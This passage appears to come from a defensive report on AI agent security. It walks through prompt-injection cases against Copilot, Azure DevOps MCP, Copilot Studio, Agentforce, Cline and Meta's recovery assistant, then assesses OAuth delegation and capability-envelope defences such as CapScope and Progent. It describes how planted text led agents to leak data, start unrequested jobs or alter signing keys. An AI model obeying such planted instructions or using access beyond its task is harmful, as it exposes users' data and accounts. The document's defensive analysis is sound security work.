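Copilot's permission rules were little help because the recipient was entitled to see the data. Aim Labs, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Rules about who may open which file don't prevent the email and the data from ending up in the same context.

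Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its report on June 11. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but said customers didn't need to do anything because it had fixed the problem on its side. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*, Microsoft also said that no attackers had obtained sensitive user data, which would make EchoLeak a demonstration.

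The patch blocked one attack, but Copilot still had access to its user's mail and files, because it would be of little use without them. In 2026 the security firm Varonis found another way to reach that data. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, this newer attack, SearchLeak, could extract data from a victim's mailbox, calendar and stored files after one click on a link. Microsoft has fixed that flaw as well.

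Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where programming teams store code, run automated jobs and plan their work. Microsoft supplies an MCP server that lets an agent operate the service with its user's permissions. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm Manifold in which a contributor exploited a code reviewer's permissions. The contributor proposed a code change and hid instructions in its description. The reviewer saw nothing odd, but the reviewer's agent received the hidden text. The agent started an automated job in a different project, read a confidential wiki page that the contributor couldn't open, and posted the page as a comment where the contributor could read it.

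To review the change, the agent needed to read it, probably along with some of the surrounding code, and comment on it. Manifold says the reviewer's access also covered source code, secrets (such as passwords and keys) and work items from other projects. It considers this extra access typical, because reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they check.

Starting the job and reading the wiki page both used permissions the task didn't require. Posting the comment was within the task, at least if calls are counted as in Ana's table, because a reviewing agent has to be able to comment on the change it is reviewing. Only the comment's contents were wrong, as in variant C. An attacker can therefore use a call outside the task to fetch the data and a call within the task to deliver it.

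The attack worked only if the reviewer had more access than the contributor and the agent could run tools without asking. Manifold tested it with approval prompts switched off. With prompts on, the reviewer might have become suspicious when a code review involved running a job in someone else's project. The attack worked with both GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, so it doesn't depend on a quirk of one product.

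Microsoft's server already marked text from wiki pages and build logs as untrusted, but not the descriptions of proposed changes. The Hacker News found this gap still open on July 21, 2026. Closing it should make the agent less likely to follow hidden text, but the credentials would still give it the same access.

*Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the British environment department (Defra), explains that administrators can already restrict the agent to certain areas of Azure DevOps, such as work items, repositories or wikis. A reviewing agent with no access to wikis couldn't have read Manifold's confidential page. But the attack crossed from one project to another, and the setting restricts access by type of material, not by project, so the agent could still have read code from other projects.

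### Agents with an organisation's access

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build agents and attach connectors, which link an agent to mail, files and other services. The agent then acts with the authority of those connections. The firm Capsule Security found that text typed into a form could take over an agent that processed the submissions. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the text could make the agent send data to an attacker's server.

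An agent of this kind only has to read a submission and perhaps file or acknowledge it, but the connectors also made it possible to send the company's other data to a stranger. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* says the data left through a connected email action and calls the connectors' authority broad. It also notes that the product's defences detected the leak but did not block it.

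MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, the flaw's entry in the public catalogue, classes it as command injection. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) lists its severity as 7.5 out of 10 and Microsoft's status as "Not Exploited", so this was another demonstration as far as anyone has reported. Microsoft fixed the flaw through updates to its own cloud service, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-21520*. Claw Times dates the patch to January 15, 2026, and claims that it didn't fully stop data from leaking. That claim is unconfirmed, and STAR Labs lists an official fix.

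Capsule found a similar problem in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default for the agent's email actions. The confirmation step doesn't change which sources the agent can read, but it puts a check on every path that ends in email, provided that the person reads what they approve.

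Cline's case did end in an intrusion. Cline is a popular open-source programming agent. In December 2025 its developers added a separate agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports and requests on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report or request, and the agent could run shell commands while handling it.

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that the sorting agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to the list of reports, but not change the code. However, the process it ran in shared a store of temporary files with the process that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who took over the sorting agent could tamper with those files, gain control of the nightly process, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

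An agent that sorts reports needs to read them and add a label or a reply, but it doesn't need a shell. Rizwan concedes that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

The agent had no direct permission to publish software, but it could get software published, much as the Tymshare user could get the billing file overwritten. A realistic estimate of an agent's reach therefore has to include what each call makes possible next.

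The names of the credentials were misleading too. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the nightly credentials looked separate from those for ordinary releases, but the services that distribute Cline accepted them for both kinds of release.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the project, where it worked every time. According to the AI Incident Database, he said he ran no overt tests on Cline's own repository. He reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and got no useful answer until he published it on February 9. Cline then removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. During the replacement, somebody deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry programmers use to install packages, and left the exposed one active.

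On February 17, an intruder used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users hadn't asked for. That version stayed up for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security firm StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. Rizwan reports that the release contained no malicious code and that the intruder took no user data. The outcome could have been much worse, since the credentials exposed before February 9 also covered Cline's extension for code editors, and the company had recently celebrated five million installs.

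The intruder probably got in through prompt injection, but this is unproven. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the temporary files. He calls the sorting agent the most obvious route but says the actual route is unclear. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token.

Cline's repairs directly reduced what a hijacked agent could reach. The company removed the sorting agent, stopped its release processes from using the shared files, and gave up long-lived npm tokens. Rizwan promises that future automation will be read-only and have no shell access. Cline's plugin for JetBrains programming tools had never been within reach because it had its own repository and publishing credentials.

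### Meta's support assistant

Meta's account-recovery assistant helped people who were locked out of Instagram, using Meta's own authority over their accounts. Attackers could make requests directly in the chat, without planting text for the assistant to find. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker tells the assistant to link somebody else's account to a new email address. The assistant sends a code to that address, and the attacker uses the code to reset the password.

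Attackers took over accounts including those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. That total may be too high. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes its count for that state as an upper bound because some people who reset their passwords may have been the real account owners. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) dates the exposure from April 17 to May 31, 2026, and warns that intruders may have seen private messages and accessed connected Facebook or Threads accounts.

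Meta's explanation hardly involves AI. In the letter to Nebraska, the company says the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". The system should have checked that the address in the request matched the one on the account, but it sent the reset link even though the two differed.

The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* cites a different reading from the security blog The CyberSec Guru, which calls the case a textbook confused deputy because the assistant could change email addresses and reset passwords, which ordinary users couldn't do directly, and did so for people with no right to the accounts. The Decoder adds that the case is at its core a prompt injection.

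Meta's account and the confused-deputy reading are more compatible than they seem. Hardy's compiler also worked as intended, and the missing check there also concerned the rights of the person asking. If Meta's description is accurate, its recovery system as a whole was a confused deputy, whichever part contained the bug. The prompt-injection label fits less well. The attackers asked for a password reset, which the assistant was meant to provide, so they may not have needed to override any instruction.

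The Decoder and Meta also agree on the kind of repair, and neither remedy requires a model that is better at detecting lies. The Decoder argues for a fixed check before an irreversible step, such as a confirmation sent to the original email address. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and promised to correct the address check before bringing the tool back.

The case also shows how a service can limit an attacker's access. Meta wrote in its letter that an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent by text message. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video also said their method failed on accounts with this protection. Meta had a reason to play down the damage and the hackers had a reason to boast, so their agreement is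 fairly good evidence against The Decoder's report that the attackers bypassed the protection entirely.

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs that human support staff fall for such requests too. He expects many more attacks of this kind on chatbots.

### Why the cases give no rate

These cases don't provide a reliable estimate of how often agents leak data or give away accounts. Security firms, some of which sell protection for agents, choose which products to examine and have more reason to announce a successful attack on a Microsoft product than a week of failed ones.

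Calculating a rate would also require a denominator. Meta's filing in Maine gives the number of people affected but not the number of requests the assistant handled or refused. The published accounts of the Microsoft products describe what an attacker could have reached, but nobody has reported how many customers had agents set up in the vulnerable way.

Theft using valid credentials can look like ordinary use in the logs, so a company that reports no exploitation may have missed it. There could be many more real attacks than published ones, but these cases don't show how many.

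## What delegation limits and what it leaves open

Delegation protocols let Ana give her assistant less access than her password would. She approves specific access, the assistant receives a token for it, and the service can refuse any request the token doesn't cover. This helps a lot when an attacker wants something outside the token's limits, but very little when the attacker can use what the token already allows.

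### Consent, token, scope and expiry

OAuth 2.0 is older than today's AI agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an online calendar that needs to read a user's itinerary from an airline. With OAuth, the user can authorise this without giving the calendar her airline password, and the calendar can keep checking her flights while she is offline.

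Ana's assistant gets its access in much the same way. The host program sends her to an authorisation server, where she logs in, so the host program never handles her password. The server then shows her a consent screen listing the access the assistant has requested. If she approves, the server issues the host program an access token for her company's services.

The token's scope is a label that determines which kinds of operations the token allows. Each service defines its own scopes, and they tend to be broad. For example, a scope called mail.send would normally cover every email Ana could send, to anyone.

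The token also has an expiry time, after which the service rejects it. But the host program may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking Ana again. The assistant can therefore keep its access for months, even if each access token lasts only an hour. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group that works on agent standards, considers refresh tokens particularly important for agents because an agent may keep working long after the user's last interaction.

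### Whether the service sees the agent

The mail service may be unable to detect that a program is acting for Ana. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the assistant gets some or all of Ana's rights and the service can't tell it apart from her. In delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity, and the service can identify both Ana and the assistant acting for her.

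Impersonation and delegation differ only in the information the service receives, so an impersonation token can be the less dangerous of the two. It might allow a single operation within the next minute, while a delegation token might allow everything Ana can do.

To get a delegation token under RFC 8693, the host program sends the authorisation server one token representing Ana and another representing the assistant. It can also name the service it wants to use and the scope it needs. The server validates both tokens and may check whether Ana's contains a "may_act" field, which lists who is allowed to act for her. It then issues a new token with Ana as the subject and the assistant in the "act" (actor) field. If the host program sends only Ana's token, the result can only be impersonation.

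The act field can also record earlier actors. If the assistant passes part of the job to a helper agent, the next token can list the helper as the current actor, with the assistant nested inside as an earlier one. But Jones and colleagues require services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The mail service may consider Ana, the helper and the token's other main fields, but it can't refuse a call because the assistant appears earlier in the chain. The record of earlier actors can still help an investigator after an attack.

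### Ana's token and the three variants

Suppose the authorisation server issues this token for Ana's errand. The names are invented, but the fields are standard ones.

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "company-office",
  "exp": 1791367200,
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "ana-assistant" },
  "scope": "contacts.read mail.send"
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the services it is meant for, here an office suite that includes mail and file storage. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The server also attaches a digital signature, which lets the office suite verify where the token came from and that nobody has altered it. The assistant needs no permission to read the supplier's page, because the page is public.

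When a request arrives, the office suite checks the signature, the expiry time, the scope and the delegation chain. The table shows what happens if someone has hijacked the assistant.

| Request | Signature and expiry | Scope | Delegation chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's errand | Valid | Covers sending mail | Ana to her assistant | Accepted |
| Variant A: share a folder | Valid | Doesn't cover file sharing | Ana to her assistant | Refused |
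| Variant A, if the token also has files.share | Valid | Covers file sharing | Ana to her assistant | Accepted |
| Variant B: email a different recipient | Valid | Covers sending mail | Ana to her assistant | Accepted |
| Variant C: email the manager unwanted contents | Valid | Covers sending mail | Ana to her assistant | Accepted |

The signature, expiry and chain are the same in every row. Planted text changes what the assistant requests, but the assistant is the same program with the same token, and Ana did authorise it to act for her. Only the scope can make a difference, and only in variant A.

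Even that protection depends on how the company set up the assistant. Ana may want it to share files next week, so its developer has a reason to request files.share when she first logs in, which spares her another consent screen later. If the developer does this, Variant A succeeds even during a task that has nothing to do with files.

Variant B succeeds because mail.send covers sending email in general and the token has no field for a recipient. Variant C succeeds for a similar reason, but the token still limits what the attacker can put in the email. A false claim about the supplier's bank details requires only mail.send. This token doesn't let the assistant read Ana's private notes, so the email could include a passage from them only if an earlier task had already put the notes in the assistant's context. A token that covered both reading notes and sending mail would let the assistant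 read the notes and send the passage.

### What identity controls achieve

Identity controls are still useful because they solve several problems that a shared password creates, some of which matter a lot after an attack.

A delegation token helps with attribution because the service can record both Ana and her assistant. An investigator can then separate the emails Ana sent herself from the ones her assistant sent. South and colleagues propose an extension of OAuth that would let outside services do this too. It uses one token for the user's identity, another for the agent's, and a delegation token that the user signs and which refers to the other two. A service could then verify that it was dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represented, and what the user had allowed.

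A better record doesn't necessarily shift the blame, however. South and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its online chatbot had told a customer. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's digital infrastructure and held the airline responsible. Ana's company might also be held responsible for a damaging email, even if it produced a log showing that the assistant, not Ana, had sent it.

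Delegation also makes access easier to revoke. The company can cancel the assistant's tokens while Ana carries on working. This may not stop the assistant at once, because a token exchange under RFC 8693 creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling the old token doesn't automatically cancel the new one, so it helps if the new one expires quickly. Some actions can also go ahead after permission for them is withdrawn. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives the example of a message that is already in a queue when somebody withdraws approval for it.

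Short lifetimes limit the damage from stolen tokens too. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The token used against Cline still worked eight days after Khan made the flaw public. A one-hour token would have expired long before then, although a thief could still have used it immediately after stealing it. The audience field also helps, because a service should reject a token meant for another service. Neither measure hinders prompt injection, which doesn't require a stolen token.

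Giving each agent its own identity also lets a company stop using shared service accounts, which are accounts for software instead of a person. When several agents log in through one account, the company can't tell from the log which one made a request, and closing the account stops them all. The account also needs every permission that any of them needs. If three agents each need two different permissions, the shared account has six, and each agent has four it doesn't need. With separate identities, each agent can have only its own two. If the company copies all six permissions to every new identity, it will get better logs, but a hijacked agent will be able to reach just as much as before.

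### Where the standards stand

MCP, the protocol that connects many agents to their tools, has an authorisation specification built on OAuth. The July 2026 revision was still current in September, according to *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), an explainer from WorkOS, which sells login software. Under the specification, the agent's host program requests a token from an authorisation server and presents it to the MCP server, which checks the token before running a tool.

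But the Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization* (2026) makes all of this optional. It recommends that servers reached over the web follow the specification, and recommends against following it for servers connected through a local program's standard input and output. A developer can therefore comply with MCP without having any token check of this kind.

Recent revisions to the Model Context Protocol have mostly improved how it handles credentials. The June 2025 changelog requires host programs to state which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens it could use elsewhere. The July 2026 changelog forbids a host program from reusing credentials from one authorisation server with another. Both requirements are useful against theft and impostors, but Ana's hijacked assistant would satisfy them.

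A change in the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 changelog helps more against variant A. It improves support for incremental consent, in which a program starts with a narrow scope and requests a wider one when a server refuses a call. If planted text led the assistant to try sharing a folder, Ana might see a request for access to her files while she was waiting for a summary of a web page. The request would be a good warning if she read it, but she might assume that the assistant needed the files and click yes.

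Work on the delegation chain is less settled. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications provide building blocks such as the act field but no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that RFC 8693 lacks common rules for preserving and validating a chain across services. Both are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes OAuth. Such drafts expire unless renewed, and McGuinness's was due to expire on November 1, 2026.

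The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a framework for agent identity on April 17, 2026. According to *After the identity fix* (2026), an SC Media commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, the framework describes signed manifests for agents, authorisation checks that continue after login, and tokens that record who delegated to whom.

Zhou and Zhang conclude that MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, standardise authentication and fairly coarse scopes. They also stress that permission at one boundary doesn't establish permission at the next, so an agent allowed to read a document isn't automatically allowed to send it to someone.

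### Grants that name the payee and the amount

If the mail.send scope is too broad to stop variant B, the obvious response is to write a narrower grant, and OAuth has had a way to do this since before the current generation of agents. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a field called "authorization_details" for permissions that a simple scope label can't express, such as permission to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A. The authorisation server shows the user the details, she approves them, and the bank receives them with the token and can refuse any other payment.

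Ana's company could use the same format for email. RFC 9396 lets each service define its own types of grant, so one for her errand might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "send_email",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "ana-manager",
  "max_messages": 1
}
```

This grant would stop variant A because it doesn't cover files, and variant B because it names the recipient. Variant C would still work, since the grant doesn't restrict the contents. In some settings, stopping the first two variants would prevent most of the harm. For example, an attacker other than Merchant A gains little by hijacking an agent that may only pay 123.50 euros to Merchant A.

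However, the mail service has to support all this. Lodderstedt and colleagues let each deployment decide how services process the details. If Ana's mail service checks only that the token permits sending, the recipient field has no effect. Another obstacle, which Zehavi (2026) identifies in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, is that RFC 9396 defines no standard way for a program to find out what a given type of grant should contain, so developers have to arrange this among themselves.

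The access a program gets also depends on how the grant is worded. A program that requests read and write access to contacts and photos in a single entry gets all four combinations, including the right to change contacts. If it only needs to read contacts and change photos, it has to use two separate entries. RFC 9396 has no general method for deciding whether one grant is narrower than another, because the answer depends on what each service means by its terms. Permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another.

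The protection also depends on who fills in the recipient, since Ana's request didn't include an address. If software looks it up before the assistant reads the supplier's page, the page can't influence the grant. If the assistant requests the grant after reading the page, planted text can supply the address, and Ana's only protection is to check the consent screen carefully.

South and colleagues' own proposal has the same problem. They suggest letting a language model translate a user's plain instructions, such as allowing access to one project's folders but not to the financial ones, into formal access rules that the user then reviews. They warn that prompt injection could lead the model to write or accept a policy broader than the user intended, and that reviewers may miss subtle errors. They think keeping the permission instructions separate from the ordinary conversation reduces this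 risk but doesn't remove it.

They recommend relying mainly on rules about resources, such as which folders an agent may open, because ordinary software can enforce these even when the model has been fooled. Rules about tasks are harder to write down. A service can easily check whether a file is in a permitted folder, but checking whether opening it helps to "draft a financial report" is much harder.

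### A separate relation to each resource

In *Overlaying Governance*, Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026) object to putting all of an agent's limits in a token, because the token's contents stay fixed while the agent's situation changes. They propose a live database of relations between users, agents and resources. Before an agent acts, enforcement software checks the database to see whether the agent currently has the required relation to the resource.

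An agent *a* may view a document *o* only if there is a human user *u* for whom all three of these conditions hold:

1. *u* may view *o*.
2. An unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from *u* to *a*.
3. *a* has an active session in a scope that covers *o*.

Here a scope is an area of work, such as a project or department, not a label on a token. Ibrahim and Li prove, under certain assumptions about the company's existing permission rules, that their system authorises an agent only if these conditions hold. The user can attach conditions to a delegation, such as an expiry time or a requirement that the agent work inside the company network. When a condition is no longer met, the agent loses access at the next check, even if nobody cancels a token.

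In Ibrahim and Li's main example, a developer named Alice delegates to a planning agent. The planner lets a second agent read a design document, which contains a planted instruction to push the project's code to production. The instruction may influence the reading agent, but that agent has no relation to the code repository, so the system refuses the attempt. They note that this result holds only if every access goes through the enforcement software.

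The extra checks are quick. In the largest test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relations, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, roughly 30% longer than in the same database without agents. The mean more than doubled, so some checks were much slower than the median. Ibrahim and Li tested speed and proved properties of the permission model, but didn't run prompt injection attacks against working agents.

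Ibrahim and Li's own example suggests how such an attack could succeed. The planner may receive a report from the reading agent, and it can also give a coding agent access to the repository. If the planted instruction survives in the report, the planner may grant that access and request the push. All three conditions hold, because Alice is allowed to commit code, the chain leads back to her and the session is active. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that the push becomes possible if the coding agent receives repository access separately, but in their example a language model decides whether to grant that access.

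In Ana's errand, this system would block variant A as long as her assistant had no delegated relation to her drive. It could block variant B only if it treated recipients as resources. One of Ibrahim and Li's tests is modelled on Slack, where each channel has its own posting permissions, so a delegation covering only the manager's channel would block posts to any other channel. Email addresses usually have no such permissions, so somebody would have to add them. The system would allow variant C either way, because the assistant has every relation it needs to write to Ana's manager.

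### Whether anyone asked

Nik Kale, a CoSAI member who contributes to IETF groups on agent identity, argues in an SC Media commentary that solving the identity problem would leave the confused deputy problem in place. In his example, an agent summarises a PDF containing hidden instructions, and in the same session changes a customer's email address to one the attacker controls and triggers a password reset. The agent's credentials are narrow and short-lived and its delegation chain is intact, but nobody asked for the email change or the reset.

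Kale argues that identity controls establish who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for it. Ana's token, for example, specifies Ana, her assistant, a class of operations and an expiry time, and these stay the same whether the next email was Ana's idea or the supplier's. A longer delegation chain or a stronger signature wouldn't show whose idea it was.

He overstates the case when he says that all these controls answer the same question. In his own table, authorisation checks what an agent may access, not just who it is. If a grant is narrow enough, a valid token can also be good evidence that the user asked for the action. For example, if Ana has just approved a payment of 123.50 euros to Merchant A, and the bank accepts the token only once and only for that payment, her consent and her request are practically the same thing.

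But few of the calls an agent makes are like that. Ana delegates the errand partly to avoid working out the details, and a broad grant saves her from approving each call. She could approve them one by one, but South and colleagues warn of prompt fatigue, in which people faced with frequent requests start granting them without checking them properly. Kale would instead have software outside the model attach a signed record of the original request to each tool call, so that the tool can compare the two.

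A grant can't specify some details, such as the wording of a summary that hasn't been written yet. Even with the narrowest practical token, Ana's assistant could send the manager a false account number for the supplier, and the log would correctly show that it did so on her behalf.

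## Capability envelopes: limiting an agent to what the task needs

Ana's token gives her assistant the same access whether it is following her instructions or text that someone else planted in the supplier's page. A capability envelope is a tighter limit for a single task. It restricts which operations the agent may use and which resources it may use them on. Software outside the model sets the envelope before the agent reads any untrusted content.

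If *R* is the agent's reach and *L* is the set of calls its envelope allows, a hijacked agent can make only the calls in *R* ∩ *L*. Ideally, *L* equals *N*, the set of calls the task needs. Ana's errand needs only three. An envelope limited to those three would stop variants A and B but not variant C, because it allows emails to her manager regardless of what they contain.

Researchers haven't settled on a name for this limit. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) calls it an authority envelope, *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) calls it an intent certificate, *APEX* (2026) calls it a contract, and *Agent libOS* (2026) calls it a Task Authority Manifest. The details differ, but the limit always comes from a trusted source, and nothing the agent reads later can widen it.

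### CapScope's rules

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which applies this idea to coding agents. These agents read and edit files and run commands, often with ambient authority over their whole working area.

CapScope gives the agent a set of capabilities instead. Each capability is a pair

c = (e, φ)

where *e* is an effect type (Read, Write or Exec, which means running a command) and φ is a predicate, a test that comes out true or false for the arguments of a call. For example, a capability might combine Write with the test "the path is inside src/", the folder that holds the source code. The software resolves shortcuts in the path before testing it, so an agent can't escape the folder by writing a path that leads back out.

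For commands, the predicate checks the program and its arguments against a list of permitted ones. It checks each part of a compound command separately, so an agent that may run pytest, a testing program, can't add a second command to the same line unless that command is also permitted.

Capabilities enter the system through a rule called Mint. A separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but none of their contents, and predicts what access the task will need. Ordinary software then validates this prediction and turns it into a set of capabilities. This set is the ceiling, *D*, for the whole task:

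D = P(I)

Here *I* is the trusted input and *P* is the policy the software has compiled.

The software freezes the permission ceiling before the agent opens any file, because an attacker could have written any of those files. If the model could revise the ceiling after reading the project's documentation, a sentence planted there could persuade it to add a permission. The predicted ceiling may still be wrong, but file contents can't be the cause. File names might still affect the prediction, but Bouras and colleagues did not test them.

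The Derive rule applies when an agent delegates part of the job to a sub-agent. The delegating agent requests some capabilities for it, and the software grants only the requests that fit under the ceiling:

granted = { c′ in the request : c′ ⪯ c for some c in D }

The expression *c′* ⪯ *c* means that both capabilities have the same effect type and that *c* accepts every argument that *c′* accepts. An agent whose ceiling covers writing anywhere in src/ can therefore give a sub-agent permission to write src/parser.py, but an agent whose ceiling covers only that file can't grant permission to write to the whole folder. If the sub-agent delegates further, its own capabilities replace *D* in the rule.

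Finally, Invoke decides whether a proposed call runs. An agent with a set of capabilities Σ may call tool *t* with arguments *a* only if

there is some (e, φ) in Σ with effect(t) = e and φ(a) = true

The host program stores the capabilities outside the model's context, so the model never handles them directly. The host checks this condition before every call. Because Derive can only narrow what Mint created, no agent can exceed the original ceiling, whatever it reads.

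### The signing key

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the rules with a developer who asks for a fix to failing login tests. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, gives the tests to a runner and the code changes to a patcher. The ceiling covers reading the project, writing in src/, and running pytest and one other checking program. Within that ceiling, the runner may read the tests and run pytest, and the patcher may edit the source.

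An attacker has tampered with a test so that its output contains an official-looking note. According to the note, a signing key has changed, and writing the new key into src/auth/keys.py will repair the build. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge login tokens.

CapScope blocks the edit requested in the note because the runner, which read the note, has no Write capability. A list of forbidden files and commands wouldn't catch the edit, because it is an ordinary change to an ordinary source file. Even a policy written for this particular task would allow it if all the agents shared that policy, since the patcher has to write in src/.

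The runner can still report the note to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator treats the note as true, it can send the patcher a request to change the key, and the ceiling allows that request.

### The experiment

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted a request for an unnecessary action in one of five places: the project's README, an instruction file called AGENTS.md that coding agents load automatically, a skill file (a reusable set of instructions), a comment in the source code, or the test output. They ran each combination three times under each of four kinds of authorisation, for a total of 300 runs. Every run used the model qwen3.5-flash and the same team of agents.

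| Authorisation | Injected action ran | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list achieved almost nothing, because the injected actions were things a developer might reasonably want on another day. The shared policy helped by removing operations the task didn't need, but 33 attacks still got through. A shared policy has to include everything that any of the agents needs. If the agents' needs are *N*₁, *N*₂ and so on, each agent gets

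N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ

and its excess includes whatever the others need and it doesn't. Narrowing the policy further would stop one of the agents from doing its job.

CapScope doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. The model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the software let the action through in three.

All three of those attacks came from AGENTS.md, which was tested in 15 runs. Bouras and colleagues give two explanations for such failures. A grant can be wider than the sub-agent's job requires, such as a whole folder when the job involves one file. Planted text can also influence how the orchestrator describes the job, which can lead to a grant that includes what the attacker wants. Text in AGENTS.md can have this influence because the orchestrator normally reads that file, but it also normally reads the README and skill files, and no attack from those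 succeeded. Three cases are too few to explain why AGENTS.md was worse.

The 75 runs are also too few to give a precise success rate. Even if they were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. The improvement over 33 is still far too large to be chance, though it was measured with one model on five easy bugs.

CapScope's mean time was more than double that of ambient authority. Its median was 208 seconds, but five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised the mean. Part of the delay came from the model retrying the injected action, which it did in 27 of the 34 runs where it proposed that action. Bouras and colleagues couldn't separate the time spent on retries from the time spent preparing grants and starting sub-agents.

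### Who writes the envelope

CapScope lets a model write the envelope once and then locks it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also has a model write the first version from the user's request, but allows revisions. Its policy is a list of rules, each specifying a tool and conditions on that tool's arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

As the agent learns more, the model may propose a new policy. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows. An SMT solver, a program that can determine whether one logical condition implies another, checks whether the proposed policy *P′* satisfies

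A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If it does, the new policy can only be narrower or the same, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. Under this arrangement, Ana's assistant could look up her manager's address first, narrow its mail permission to that address, and only then open the supplier's page.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The policy reduced it to 2.5% before any revisions. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Those tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

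In the main tests, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion, to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore measures how well the model wrote and revised the policies, but not what the solver adds, because nobody acted on its warnings. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may relax the limits when tool results contain an attack. The solver would flag such a change, but that protects the user only if somebody refuses it. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

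In *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), a developer writes a policy for an application in advance. For each call, the agent must obtain a short-lived signed token for one action on one resource. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single payment.

AgentCap issues a token only if seven conditions hold. The agent must not be under quarantine, the requested capability must exist, and the agent's trust score must be high enough. The agent must have completed any required earlier steps, and the new token must not give it a forbidden combination of capabilities. The declared purpose must be on the capability's list of allowed purposes, and protected arguments must come from acceptable sources.

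The model declares its own purpose, so a hijacked one can pick a purpose from the list. Suresh and Gao acknowledge this and don't treat the declaration as evidence of good intentions. The ban on combinations is more useful because a policy can forbid an agent from having both access to private data and a way to send it out.

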